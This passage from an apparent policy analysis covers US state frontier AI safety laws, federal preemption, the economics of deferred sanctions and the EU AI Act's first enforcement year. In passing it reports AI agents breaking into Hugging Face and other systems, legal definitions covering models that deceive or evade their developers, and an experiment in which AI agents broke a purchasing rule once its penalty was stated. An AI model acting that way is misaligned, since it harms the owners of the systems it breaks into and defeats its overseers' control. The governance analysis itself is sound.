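The Illinois text gives start dates for only some of its duties, so the general start date comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* describes protection for workers who raise safety concerns, but the amended article of the New York law contains no such protection.

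The acts go beyond what was promised at Seoul. All three forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk and require large developers to send the state summaries of any assessment of the risks from using models inside the company, by default every three months. New York also lets an office in its Department of Financial Services write further rules, including extra reporting requirements, so its law could become stricter without another vote.

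The penalties are limited. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face it, although a company could be fined for several violations. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must also publish a basic report with each new model and report serious incidents, but the acts set no fine for failing to do so, because the penalty clauses in all three cover only large developers.

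### Audits in Illinois and California

The Illinois act settles several points that the White House accord leaves open. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor may see unredacted documents and must report any material deviations from the act's requirements, which include following the company's own safety policy. The company must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

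The first weak point is that the company only has to give the state the redacted version too, so officials depend partly on what it chooses to remove. However, the act limits redactions to matters such as trade secrets and security, and requires the company to explain them. The second weak point is that the auditor checks whether the company follows its own rules, so an undemanding policy could pass every year. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), which welcomes the audits, describes them as confirming compliance with the companies' own standards.

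Newsom signed a separate California law on audit standards on 9 September 2026. The text, given in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also decide how to suspend them for conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor security. CIO Dive reported that, at the same time, Newsom signed a companion bill that creates a state register of AI auditors.

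The law expressly does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. But in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence, though it doesn't decide the case.

As first drafted, California's SB 813 would have made a developer immune from civil claims over harm its model caused if a private body had certified the model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). CalMatters' *SB 813* reports that lawmakers weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a plaintiff could try to rebut, and then dropped the presumption too.

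Illinois will start requiring audits on the same day that California's criteria are due. Neither law refers to the other, but "generally accepted" standards for auditing frontier models hardly exist yet, so Illinois auditors could well use California's criteria.

### What is lost on the way

The Seoul thresholds were limits on the risk a company would tolerate, whereas a threshold in the state acts is the point at which a model's capabilities "could pose a catastrophic risk". Crossing it leads to mitigations and a review, but no act provides for a halt. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations also agreed at Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds, but none of the three acts contains one.

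The range of risks has also become much narrower and far more precisely defined. Seoul covered "severe risks", which the text did not define. The state acts define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

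SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which must involve death or bodily injury, harm on the catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurt nobody and cost much less than $1 billion would count only if it involved such deception. The first state with a reporting law may therefore not have required developers to report the incidents that revived the international debate.

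New York weakened its RAISE Act between passage and enforcement. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level. A first violation now costs a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. The amendment also removed an audit requirement. NYU Stern blames the changes on industry's heavy influence during the negotiations.

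### Has the promise to stop become a duty?

Under the Seoul stopping rule, a company promises to halt a model whose risks stay above the company's thresholds. No American state has made this promise a general legal duty.

Two state legislatures have passed bans close to the Seoul promise. California's SB 1047, passed in 2024, would have barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, contained a similar ban on deployment, but the amendment that replaced the article removed it. Both bans were stricter than the Seoul promise in that a court could have decided what risk was unreasonable, but weaker in that they did not stop a company from developing the model.

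The current New York and Illinois acts contain a clause that resembles a stopping rule but doesn't depend on a model's risk. Under it, no large developer "may develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement only has to identify the company, its main owners and its contacts. A company that had filed it and paid its share of the running costs could deploy a model of any risk level without breaking this clause.

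The duty can still arise indirectly, through the company's own policy. Since January 2026, California has been able to enforce a company's stopping rule if it is in that policy. Suppose a developer's published policy rules out releasing a model that gives expert help with bioweapons unless certain safeguards are in place. If the developer releases the model without them, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking the policy.

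However, the company can change the policy. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish and justify a material change, so it could relax its stopping rule, release the model and announce the new rule afterwards. It would have to summarise its risk assessment when it released the model, which might reveal the change. A company can also leave out a stopping rule from the start, because the acts don't include a commitment to stop among the topics a policy must cover. A developer with a strict, exact stopping rule takes on a legal risk that a competitor with a vague one avoids, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

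Outside the United States, the closest equivalent is in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, whose signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

### Federal bills and the override of state law

Congress has not passed a frontier safety law, but it can override, or *preempt*, state laws. The Senate rejected a broad attempt to do so in July 2025, voting 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

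The White House has also lobbied states directly. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the administration wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and the bill died in the Senate. Fiefia has since won a Senate seat and plans to reintroduce it.

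The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It uses the same computing threshold as the state acts. A month earlier, the two had circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Those are the main subjects of all three state acts.

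On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill in which the federal rules would set a minimum, so more protective state laws would remain in force. That would matter most for Illinois, which could keep its audit requirement even if Congress chose a weaker one. The full revised text has not appeared. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

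Anthropic has drafted its own federal bill and had been circulating the confidential text in Congress when Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. By the time officials could prove that, it might be too late to prevent the catastrophe. Still, the draft goes further than the three state acts on this point, because they give no official the power to block a model for being dangerous. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

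The arguments over preemption are partly about cost. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, wants one national standard and argues that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his argument and the replies. Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI", and the privacy advocate Alan Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections.

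The cost argument is weaker for frontier safety because the three acts share most of their definitions, and their main duties fall only on companies with over $500 million in revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the acts a de facto national standard. California and Illinois also accept the case for uniformity within their borders, since both acts stop cities and counties from making their own rules on the subject.

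Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress in the November elections. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects them to press for frontier safety legislation but calls the scope and timing uncertain under divided government. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says the states may move faster.

### Preparation for law, or a substitute for it?

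People who see voluntary texts as preparation for law claim that the texts lead companies to develop safety practices, that lawmakers then adopt those practices and their wording, and that the law would have come later or been worse without the texts.

The statutes partly support the first claim. California and New York both recorded in their findings that publishing safety policies had already become a best practice among major developers. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published such policies in 2023, before the Seoul summit, so the summit may have mainly spread an existing practice.

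The evidence for the second claim is better. The Seoul text and SB 53 both cover thresholds, mitigations, security for unreleased model weights and internal accountability. The same ten topics for a safety policy then appear in New York and Illinois. Legislatures are clearly reusing each other's wording. It is harder to say how much of it came from Seoul, because SB 53 credits a group of California experts and does not mention the summit.

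The third claim is about what would have happened otherwise, so no statute can settle it. The best evidence for it is that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and, exactly a year later, signed a bill that mostly required what large developers already did. This suggests that existing practice made a law easier to pass but also capped what the law could require.

Sceptics reply that lawmakers delay while companies appear to regulate themselves, that the largest companies shape whatever law follows, and that a weak law then keeps out stronger ones. The states offer little support for the claim about delay, since sixteen months from a summit promise to a signed statute is fast for a legislature. The federal government is a better example for the sceptics, because Congress still hasn't passed a frontier AI law. The administration also helped stop a state bill, but it did so seven months before it announced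 a voluntary accord, so the accord can't have been the reason.

The claim that large companies shape the law is the strongest of the three. During negotiations, New York dropped its audit requirement and cut its maximum penalties by 90%, and all three states let each company set its own thresholds. But California's lawmakers removed the liability shield from SB 813, and Illinois kept its audit requirement despite what NYU Stern calls a fierce tech lobby. Anthropic and OpenAI did not join that lobby. They may have thought audits were right, but large companies can also afford an auditor more easily than the rivals that the law may cover later.

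The sceptics' claim that a weak law keeps out stronger ones fits New York, whose governor used California's milder text as leverage against the RAISE Act, but not Illinois, which started from the same text and added the audit that New York had dropped. A weaker law in one state cannot stop another state from going further, but a federal statute can, so the sceptics have more to fear from the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause than from the Seoul commitments.

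## Deferred sanctions and the case for expecting them to work

A promise can become law years before anyone can be punished for breaking it. Illinois, for example, can't fine a developer for skipping an audit until 2028. A *deferred sanction* is a penalty that a government has announced or enacted but cannot impose until a later date or event. Governments that defer a penalty usually hope that companies will change their conduct before it arrives. Whether companies do depends partly on the kind of deferral.

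### Five kinds of deferred sanction

| Kind | What makes the penalty available | Can the authority punish earlier conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| Grace period | A date, after the duty itself has begun | Not during the period; afterwards it depends on the law, but a breach that continues past the date is open to punishment |
| Later start date | The date on which the duty begins | No, because there was no duty to breach |
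| Right to cure | The company's failure to fix a breach within a set time after a warning | Only if the company fails to fix it |
| Suspended penalty | A new breach, or a broken condition | Yes, the authority has already found a breach and set the penalty |
| Legislative threat | The legislature passes a law and it takes effect | Normally no |

The EU gave developers of general-purpose models a grace period. They had to comply from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce the rules until a year later. Other duties in the same law start later, including the main requirements for high-risk AI systems, which the law firm WSGR says will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Ignoring a duty before its start date is lawful, but a developer that ignores one during a grace period is breaking the law, even though nobody can fine it yet. That may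 matter to a customer whose contracts require suppliers to obey the law.

A right to cure gives a company a good reason to fix a breach but less reason to prevent one. If the law allows 60 days to fix a breach after a warning, a company can wait for the warning before complying. That does little harm when the breach is a missing document, which the company can publish within the 60 days, but it works badly when a model has broken into someone else's servers, since nobody can undo the break-in.

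A suspended penalty is like a suspended prison sentence. An authority might fine a company €50 million and collect the money only if the company breaks the rule again within two years. This puts much more pressure on companies the authority has already caught than on others.

A legislative threat imposes no duty yet. A government signals that it will pass a law if voluntary conduct falls short and implies that it will hold off if companies do what it wants. Companies must guess whether the law will pass, when it would apply, and what it would cost them.

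### The expected penalty

Suppose a company cares only about money. It complies now if:

*cost of complying < fine × chance of detection × chance that the penalty arrives on time*

A hypothetical company has a yearly turnover of €20 billion. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €600 million, and compliance would cost €40 million. The company thinks the authority has a 0.3 chance of detecting a breach and a 0.5 chance of having the power to fine on the promised date. The expected penalty is €90 million, so the company complies. If it lowers the second estimate to 0.2, the expected penalty falls to €36 million and the company waits.

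| Case | Fine | Detection | Arrival | Expected penalty | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | €600 million | 0.3 | 0.5 | €90 million | Comply |
| Postponement looks likely | €600 million | 0.3 | 0.2 | €36 million | Wait |
| The breach is harder to detect | €600 million | 0.1 | 0.5 | €30 million | Wait |
| The authority would fine only 1% of turnover | €200 million | 0.3 | 0.5 | €30 million | Wait |

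The company may comply even if it thinks the penalty is unlikely. With the full fine and a 0.3 chance of detection, it complies as long as it puts the chance that the penalty will arrive above about 0.22. But because the factors multiply, a low value for any one of them can remove the incentive to comply, even when the others are high.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a similar model for India's data protection law, but leaves out the chance of delay and adds a loss of reputation. In the model, compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, the maximum fine is 2.5 billion and the reputational loss is 1 billion. With a 15% chance that a breach occurs and leads to a sanction, a company that doesn't comply can expect to lose 525 million rupees, over five times what it saves. Even a 3% chance would make compliance worthwhile. The book concludes that detection matters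 more than raising the fine, and that an authority without enough resources will get poor compliance even with a well-drafted law.

Reputation matters even more when the sanction is deferred, because customers can leave before anyone has the power to impose a fine. In the European example with a 0.2 chance that the fine arrives, suppose detection would also cost the company €20 million in lost business either way. The expected loss rises from €36 million to €42 million, and the company complies after all. Reputation has this effect only if outsiders can learn of the breach during the deferral, which is difficult if the authority can't yet demand documents.

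### When a company would start

The model so far treats compliance as a single decision, but companies also choose when to start preparing. Suppose a duty applies from 1 January 2027, but the authority can impose fines only from 1 January 2028 and only for conduct after that date. A company needs six months to prepare. If it starts in January 2027, it pays for compliance earlier without reducing its expected penalty. If it starts in October 2027, it will still be in breach in March 2028, when it can be fined. It therefore starts on 1 July 2027, so that it complies by 1 January 2028.

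This company breaks its duty for the whole grace period, although it spends the second half of the year preparing. Someone who checked in June would find no activity and might conclude that the deferred sanction had failed, even though the company would comply fully by January. If the authority could also punish breaches from the grace period, each month of delay would increase the penalty the company could face, so it would have a reason to start straight away.

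The company makes its main decision on 1 July, so the credibility of the penalty matters most then. If ministers are openly discussing a postponement that month, the company may wait for news. Should they confirm the date in December, the company will be about six months late however seriously it now takes the threat. A government that wants companies to be ready on time has to settle doubts about the date before they would need to start preparing. (Uncertainty about the preparation itself has the opposite effect, since a careful company leaves some slack.)

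### Voluntary agreements under the threat of a law

Economists have studied legislative threats mostly in environmental policy. The standard model is in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli 1998). In it, a regulator offers a polluting firm a voluntary agreement. If the firm refuses, the legislature may pass a law, with a probability that the firm can't influence. The firm accepts any agreement that costs it no more than the probability of the law times the cost of the law. If there is a 0.4 chance of a law that would cost the firm €100 million, it will accept an agreement costing up to €40 million and refuse one costing €50 million.

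That €40 million may buy more safety than the same amount spent under a law, because a firm that can choose its own methods usually finds cheaper ones. SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of lecture notes that follows Charles Kolstad's textbook, has an exercise that shows how much this matters. Cutting pollution by *a* units brings society a benefit of 100*a* − *a*²/2. Each unit costs the firm 20 under a law and 10 under an agreement. The best law requires 80 units, because the benefit of one more unit has by then fallen to its cost of 20. The law would cost the firm 1,600, so a 0.5 chance of it represents an expected cost of 800. At 10 per unit, the firm would rather cut up to 80 units voluntarily. An even chance of a law can therefore support an agreement as demanding as the law itself. (The notes print answers half as large, but these are the figures that their formulas give.)

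The regulator would like the agreement to go even further, to 90 units, because voluntary cuts are cheaper, but the firm accepts that only if the chance of a law is at least 0.56. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), an earlier version of the work, similarly finds that a higher probability of legislation generally raises the effort that firms agree to. A high enough probability makes the socially best level possible but does not guarantee it. If AI companies think a strict law is unlikely, the model predicts that they will sign only promises that cost little to keep.

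Agreements among several firms also face what Segerson and Miceli call free-riding. A firm that stays outside an agreement still benefits if the others' efforts prevent a law. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that faces an emissions tax unless it meets a common target, and found that some firms still have a reason to take part. Suppose six firms each expect to lose €40 million from a threatened law, and four of them can prevent it by spending €30 million each. Each of the four gains by staying in if the agreement would fail without it, while the other two pay nothing. Google and Meta are in a similar position to those two, since they didn't sign the Paris Call but would benefit if it prevented a law.

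The standard model also assumes that a firm keeps an agreement once it has accepted it, but AI companies can sign and then do nothing. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) examines the case in which the regulator can punish a broken promise only by seeking a law later. The firm compares the cost of keeping its promise today with the discounted future cost of the law and of lobbying to weaken it. Suppose the law would cost €100 million and the lobbying €10 million. A firm that values a future euro at 70 cents today will keep a promise that costs up to €77 million, while a firm that values it at 30 cents will keep one that costs up to €33 million. The second firm might still sign a €40 million promise it doesn't intend to keep, in order to postpone the law.

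Political scientists have a related idea, the *shadow of hierarchy*, which holds that industry regulates itself seriously only under a credible threat that the state will use its power to command. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008), a study of European environmental policy, found that the threat of legislation made industry willing to regulate itself. This supports the economists' view of why firms agree to self-regulation, but it doesn't establish what they do afterwards. A credible threat may be necessary for self-regulation to work, but it is not always sufficient. Meyer describes a case in intermodal transport, the business of moving goods by a combination of ship, rail and road, where self-regulation failed even though the industry regarded the European Commission's threat to legislate as very credible and public bodies had a fairly high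 degree of control over the process.

### Four premises and the objections to them

The case for expecting a deferred sanction to change conduct before it takes effect can be set out as follows.

- **Premise 1:** The duty is clear enough for a company to know what it must do.
- **Premise 2:** Someone with the power to act would notice a breach.
- **Premise 3:** The penalty is large enough, compared with the cost of complying.
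- **Premise 4:** The company believes that the penalty will come.

**Conclusion:** A company that wants to avoid losses will comply, or at least prepare, before the authority can punish it.

The conclusion includes "or at least prepare" because a company may wait until the last safe moment even if all four premises are true.

*Is the duty clear?* A company can easily tell whether it has published a safety policy, but it may not know whether it has kept a model's risks acceptable. Guidance from the regulator can make a duty clearer, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that it can also make the duty weaker. Regulators often state or imply that a company that followed their guidance but still failed will only have to correct the failure for the future. This reduces an absolute duty to something like "due diligence", which demands more than reasonable care but doesn't require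 success. A company that follows the statute strictly may do more than the regulator later asks for, so it has a reason to wait for the guidance. The objection is serious for duties to control risk but fairly weak for duties to publish or notify.

Regulators may not notice a breach, because developers know far more about their models than regulators do. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out that developers usually keep their training data, training procedures and model weights private, while the regulator has to prove the breach. A regulator that can only test a model from outside also faces statistical noise, because a model that fails one sample of tests may pass another. Regulators also have limited capacity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission was about to gain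 its powers over some of the richest companies in the world.

But regulators can also learn of breaches from others. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a channel through which engineers and contractors can report a developer anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Companies that build products on another firm's model can also complain about that firm. These channels make regulators more likely to detect breaches that insiders or customers can see, but they help less when the developer never ran the test that would have revealed a danger.

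*Is the penalty large enough?* A company should weigh the €40 million cost of compliance against the fine it expects, which may be far lower than the €600 million maximum. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that regulators find it hard to justify harsh penalties for isolated failures, since no governance system can prevent every one. Stating the size of the penalty can also backfire if people start to treat it as a price. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) demonstrated this effect in experiments that gave twelve AI models purchasing tasks under an environmental rule, with approved suppliers that cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the penalty was stated, the models could treat the rule as a matter of calculation, and the calculation favoured breaking it. The experiments tested AI agents, not company boards, but the company in the expected-penalty model reasons in the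 same way when it waits.

A better defence of this premise is that fines are not the only sanction. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year of EU enforcement, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine. Suppose the invented company earns €10 million a day from a model. A 90-day withdrawal would cost it €900 million in revenue, 1.5 times the maximum fine. The threat of withdrawal changes the company's calculation only if it thinks the authority would order one, which is an even bigger step than a fine.

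The premise that the company believes the penalty will come is the weakest of the four, because companies can influence how likely the penalty is. In the earlier example, compliance cost €40 million, and the expected penalty fell from €90 million to €36 million when the chance of the penalty dropped from 0.5 to 0.2. If lobbying could cause that drop for less than €4 million, lobbying and risking the penalty would have a lower expected cost than complying. Ten similar companies working through a trade group could together spend nearly €40 million on lobbying and still expect to save money.

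Firms can also weaken a legislative threat by improving their conduct early. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, dropped the assumption that the probability of a law is fixed. Their regulator has to spend effort to get a law passed, and it spends less when firms have already made some improvements, because the law would then achieve less. Suppose a law would add benefits worth 100, and raising its chance of passing to *p* takes effort valued at 100*p*². The regulator aims for a 0.5 chance. If firms first make improvements worth 40, the law would add only 60 and the regulator aims for 0.3. Because the threat is weaker, the firms can then bargain for a weaker agreement. In the model, such early self-regulation makes society worse off if a voluntary agreement follows, but better off if the regulator can only use legislation.

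An enacted penalty is harder to remove than a legislative threat, but someone must still be willing to use it. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law. Researchers and civil society groups wrote to the Commission that the credibility of the whole AI regime depended on using penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, said the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. A company deciding whether to prepare during a deferral has no enforcement record under the new law, so it has to judge from how the authority has enforced other laws and whether the government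 has kept its earlier dates.

### Delay as preparation

Deferral can also be justified as time to prepare, even if a distant penalty deters no one. On this view, some duties are so new that companies need time to build the necessary processes, and the regulator needs time to hire staff and learn what good practice looks like. Fining a company in the first month would punish it for mistakes that neither side yet knew how to avoid. The delay therefore helps the law work, and a government could reasonably choose it even if no company had asked for it.

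The European Commission says that during the grace period its AI Office received information from developers, held technical discussions with them about how they assess and reduce risks, and built up the staff and structures it would need for enforcement. The Commission calls these discussions "a first tool of choice" and plans to continue them now that it can impose fines. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, confirms that supervision in that year was very cooperative. He also explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office's later formal requests assumed that companies had used the time to prepare.

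This argument depends much less on the size of the fine, but it conflicts with the timing model on whether to punish breaches from the grace period. If the authority can punish them later, companies have a reason to comply early but may hesitate to tell it openly about their problems. If it promises not to, companies can speak more freely but have less reason to hurry. A law could protect what companies disclose voluntarily while leaving them liable for breaches they hide, though the authority would still have to find those breaches.

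Whether a delay gives companies time to prepare or is a concession to them also depends on what has to exist before they can comply. The Illinois delay until 2028 makes sense for audits, which still lack accepted standards, but is much harder to justify for safety policies, which California already requires from the same companies.

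## The European Union's year of duties without fines

The European Union also gave companies time to prepare, and its year without fines is the nearest thing to a test of a deferred sanction on frontier AI developers. The EU's 2024 AI Act set out the duties, the maximum fine and the date from which fines would be possible, August 2026. Companies did not know whether the European Commission would use its powers after that date.

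### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The Act covers *general-purpose AI* (GPAI) models, which can do many different tasks, and calls a company that develops such a model and places it on the market a *provider*. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these providers. Some duties apply to all providers, and others only to those whose models are the most advanced and may pose *systemic risk*. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes this as a risk of large-scale harm, for example through cyberattacks, chemical or biological incidents, or loss of control. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes systemic risk when a developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, a tenth of the threshold in the American state acts.

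| Duty | Who has it | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | All GPAI providers | Authorities on request, and companies that build on the model |
| Copyright policy | All GPAI providers | The AI Office, if it asks |
| Summary of training content | All GPAI providers | The public |
| Notice that a model in development is among the most advanced | Providers of models with systemic risk | The Commission |
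| Model evaluations, and assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | Providers of models with systemic risk | The AI Office |
| Tracking and reporting of serious incidents | Providers of models with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Providers of models with systemic risk | The AI Office, if it asks |

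These duties began on 2 August 2025, but only for models that came onto the market from that day. Providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027, according to WSGR. A company that has released no new models since August 2025 may therefore be missing a document without being in breach.

The Commission's powers, which began on 2 August 2026, include fining a provider up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. For a provider with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which could be more than a small developer's yearly revenue.

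Before it fines anyone, the AI Office can demand documents, then evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary, and then require the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. If the provider offers voluntary commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can also make them legally binding and close the matter.

Lawyers give different figures for the maximum fine when a provider ignores a demand for information. Christoph gives 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, while Mondaq applies the full 3% or €15 million. Article 101 of the Act supports the higher figure. Mondaq links the lower one to a separate rule for providers of AI systems, the finished products that companies build from models.

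### The Code of Practice

The Commission published the Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover the duties of all GPAI providers, and its chapter on safety and security covers those for models with systemic risk. A company that refuses to sign the code still has these duties.

Signing mainly makes supervision easier for providers. Christoph reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, signatories can expect more trust, while other providers can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. The Commission also said in July 2025 that it would treat signatories as acting in good faith if they did not carry out every commitment immediately. This assurance gave them less protection than it suggests, because the Commission could not fine anyone that year.

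Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. She reports that Meta did not sign and that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (which she calls X), signed only the safety and security chapter. When Meta refused in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI said it supported AI safety but considered the copyright rules an overreach and other parts of the code harmful to innovation.

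Meta's complaint has some basis. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, quotes a passage of the code under which signatories manage systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. Whether the Act itself applies that early is disputed, so a signatory may be promising more than a court would require. Signatories also agree to describe how they use a model to develop or test other models, and the code counts the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. But these passages are all in the safety chapter, which xAI was willing to sign. xAI refused to sign the part about copyright and transparency, where an honest document can help someone sue the company.

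### What companies did during the grace period

The European Commission says most relevant providers have signed the code and are implementing it. It is much harder to find out what they changed during their year of talks with the AI Office. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said in October 2026 that the rules had already forced AI providers to give information to regulators, but declined to elaborate, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

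The summary of training content is the one duty that anyone can check. Providers fill in a six-page template from the AI Office covering public and private datasets, material scraped from websites, user data and synthetic data. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for every summary published by 12 January 2026 and found five. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models since the duty began.

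When the AI Office began to use its powers in August, more than 30 companies had neither published a detailed summary nor taken part in its talks. Mondaq reports that the Office then demanded that they provide summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright law. The total number of companies without a summary was probably higher, because this figure excludes any that were in talks with the Office but had not published one.

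### What the year shows about pending fines

The January count is weak evidence against the theory that a pending fine changes conduct, because a company that needs a month or two to fill in a template had no financial reason to publish it seven months before anyone could fine it. The August figure is more informative. By then companies could no longer delay without risking a fine, the duty was clear, and the AI Office could detect a breach with a web search, yet more than 30 companies had done nothing that the office could see.

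They may have thought that the Commission would pursue only the largest developers. Some may not have realised that their models met the Act's definition, and others may have believed that they had until 2027. Publishing a summary can also expose a company to claims for damages. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the summary should help parties such as copyright holders to exercise their rights. A company that trained its model on pirated books might reasonably fear damages more than a possible fine for not publishing.

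Poor documentation was also common before the duty existed. Blankvoort and colleagues cite an earlier study that found only 44.2% of models on Hugging Face had a model card, the usual page describing what a model is and how it works. So it would be wrong to blame the delay in fines for all the missing summaries.

Most large developers, by contrast, signed the code and talked to the AI Office while it had no power to fine them, as believers in deferred sanctions would predict. But they had other reasons. Many had already promised safety policies at Seoul, and from January 2026 California could fine them for not having one. They could also benefit from cooperating. The AI Office left some developers out of its first questions about security because it had recently been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

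Nobody can separate these causes, because every GPAI provider on the EU market faced the same fine from the same date. Measuring the fine's effect would require similar companies that had the same duties but no fine ahead of them. Models released before August 2025 are a poor comparison group, even though their providers have two more years, because companies tend to put less work into older models anyway. Counting the summaries again in the autumn would not help much either. The AI Office wrote to the companies with missing summaries within a month of gaining its powers, so any increase could be due to the letters rather than the deadline.

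The year counts against the strongest version of the theory, in which a clear duty and a fine with a set start date are enough to make everyone comply by the deadline. A weaker version could still be true, in which the pending fine made the large developers more cooperative or brought forward work they would have done later. The public evidence doesn't show how large any such effect was.

### The first requests for information

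A *request for information* is a regulator's formal demand for documents or answers, and it usually comes before an investigation. The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026 according to Mätzler, or on 29 August according to Mondaq. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler's firm represents providers and 29 August was a Saturday, but the Office may have sent the requests in batches.

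The Commission sent the letters about training content to the companies without summaries. It sent others to developers of some of the most advanced models, whom it did not name. It asked these developers how they protect their models from theft by people or other AI systems, what access outside evaluators get, whether they act on the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

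By then the Commission had a specific reason to ask, because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their models' break-ins in July. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to officials cited in Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating the two companies over the break-ins. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on the same report, the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

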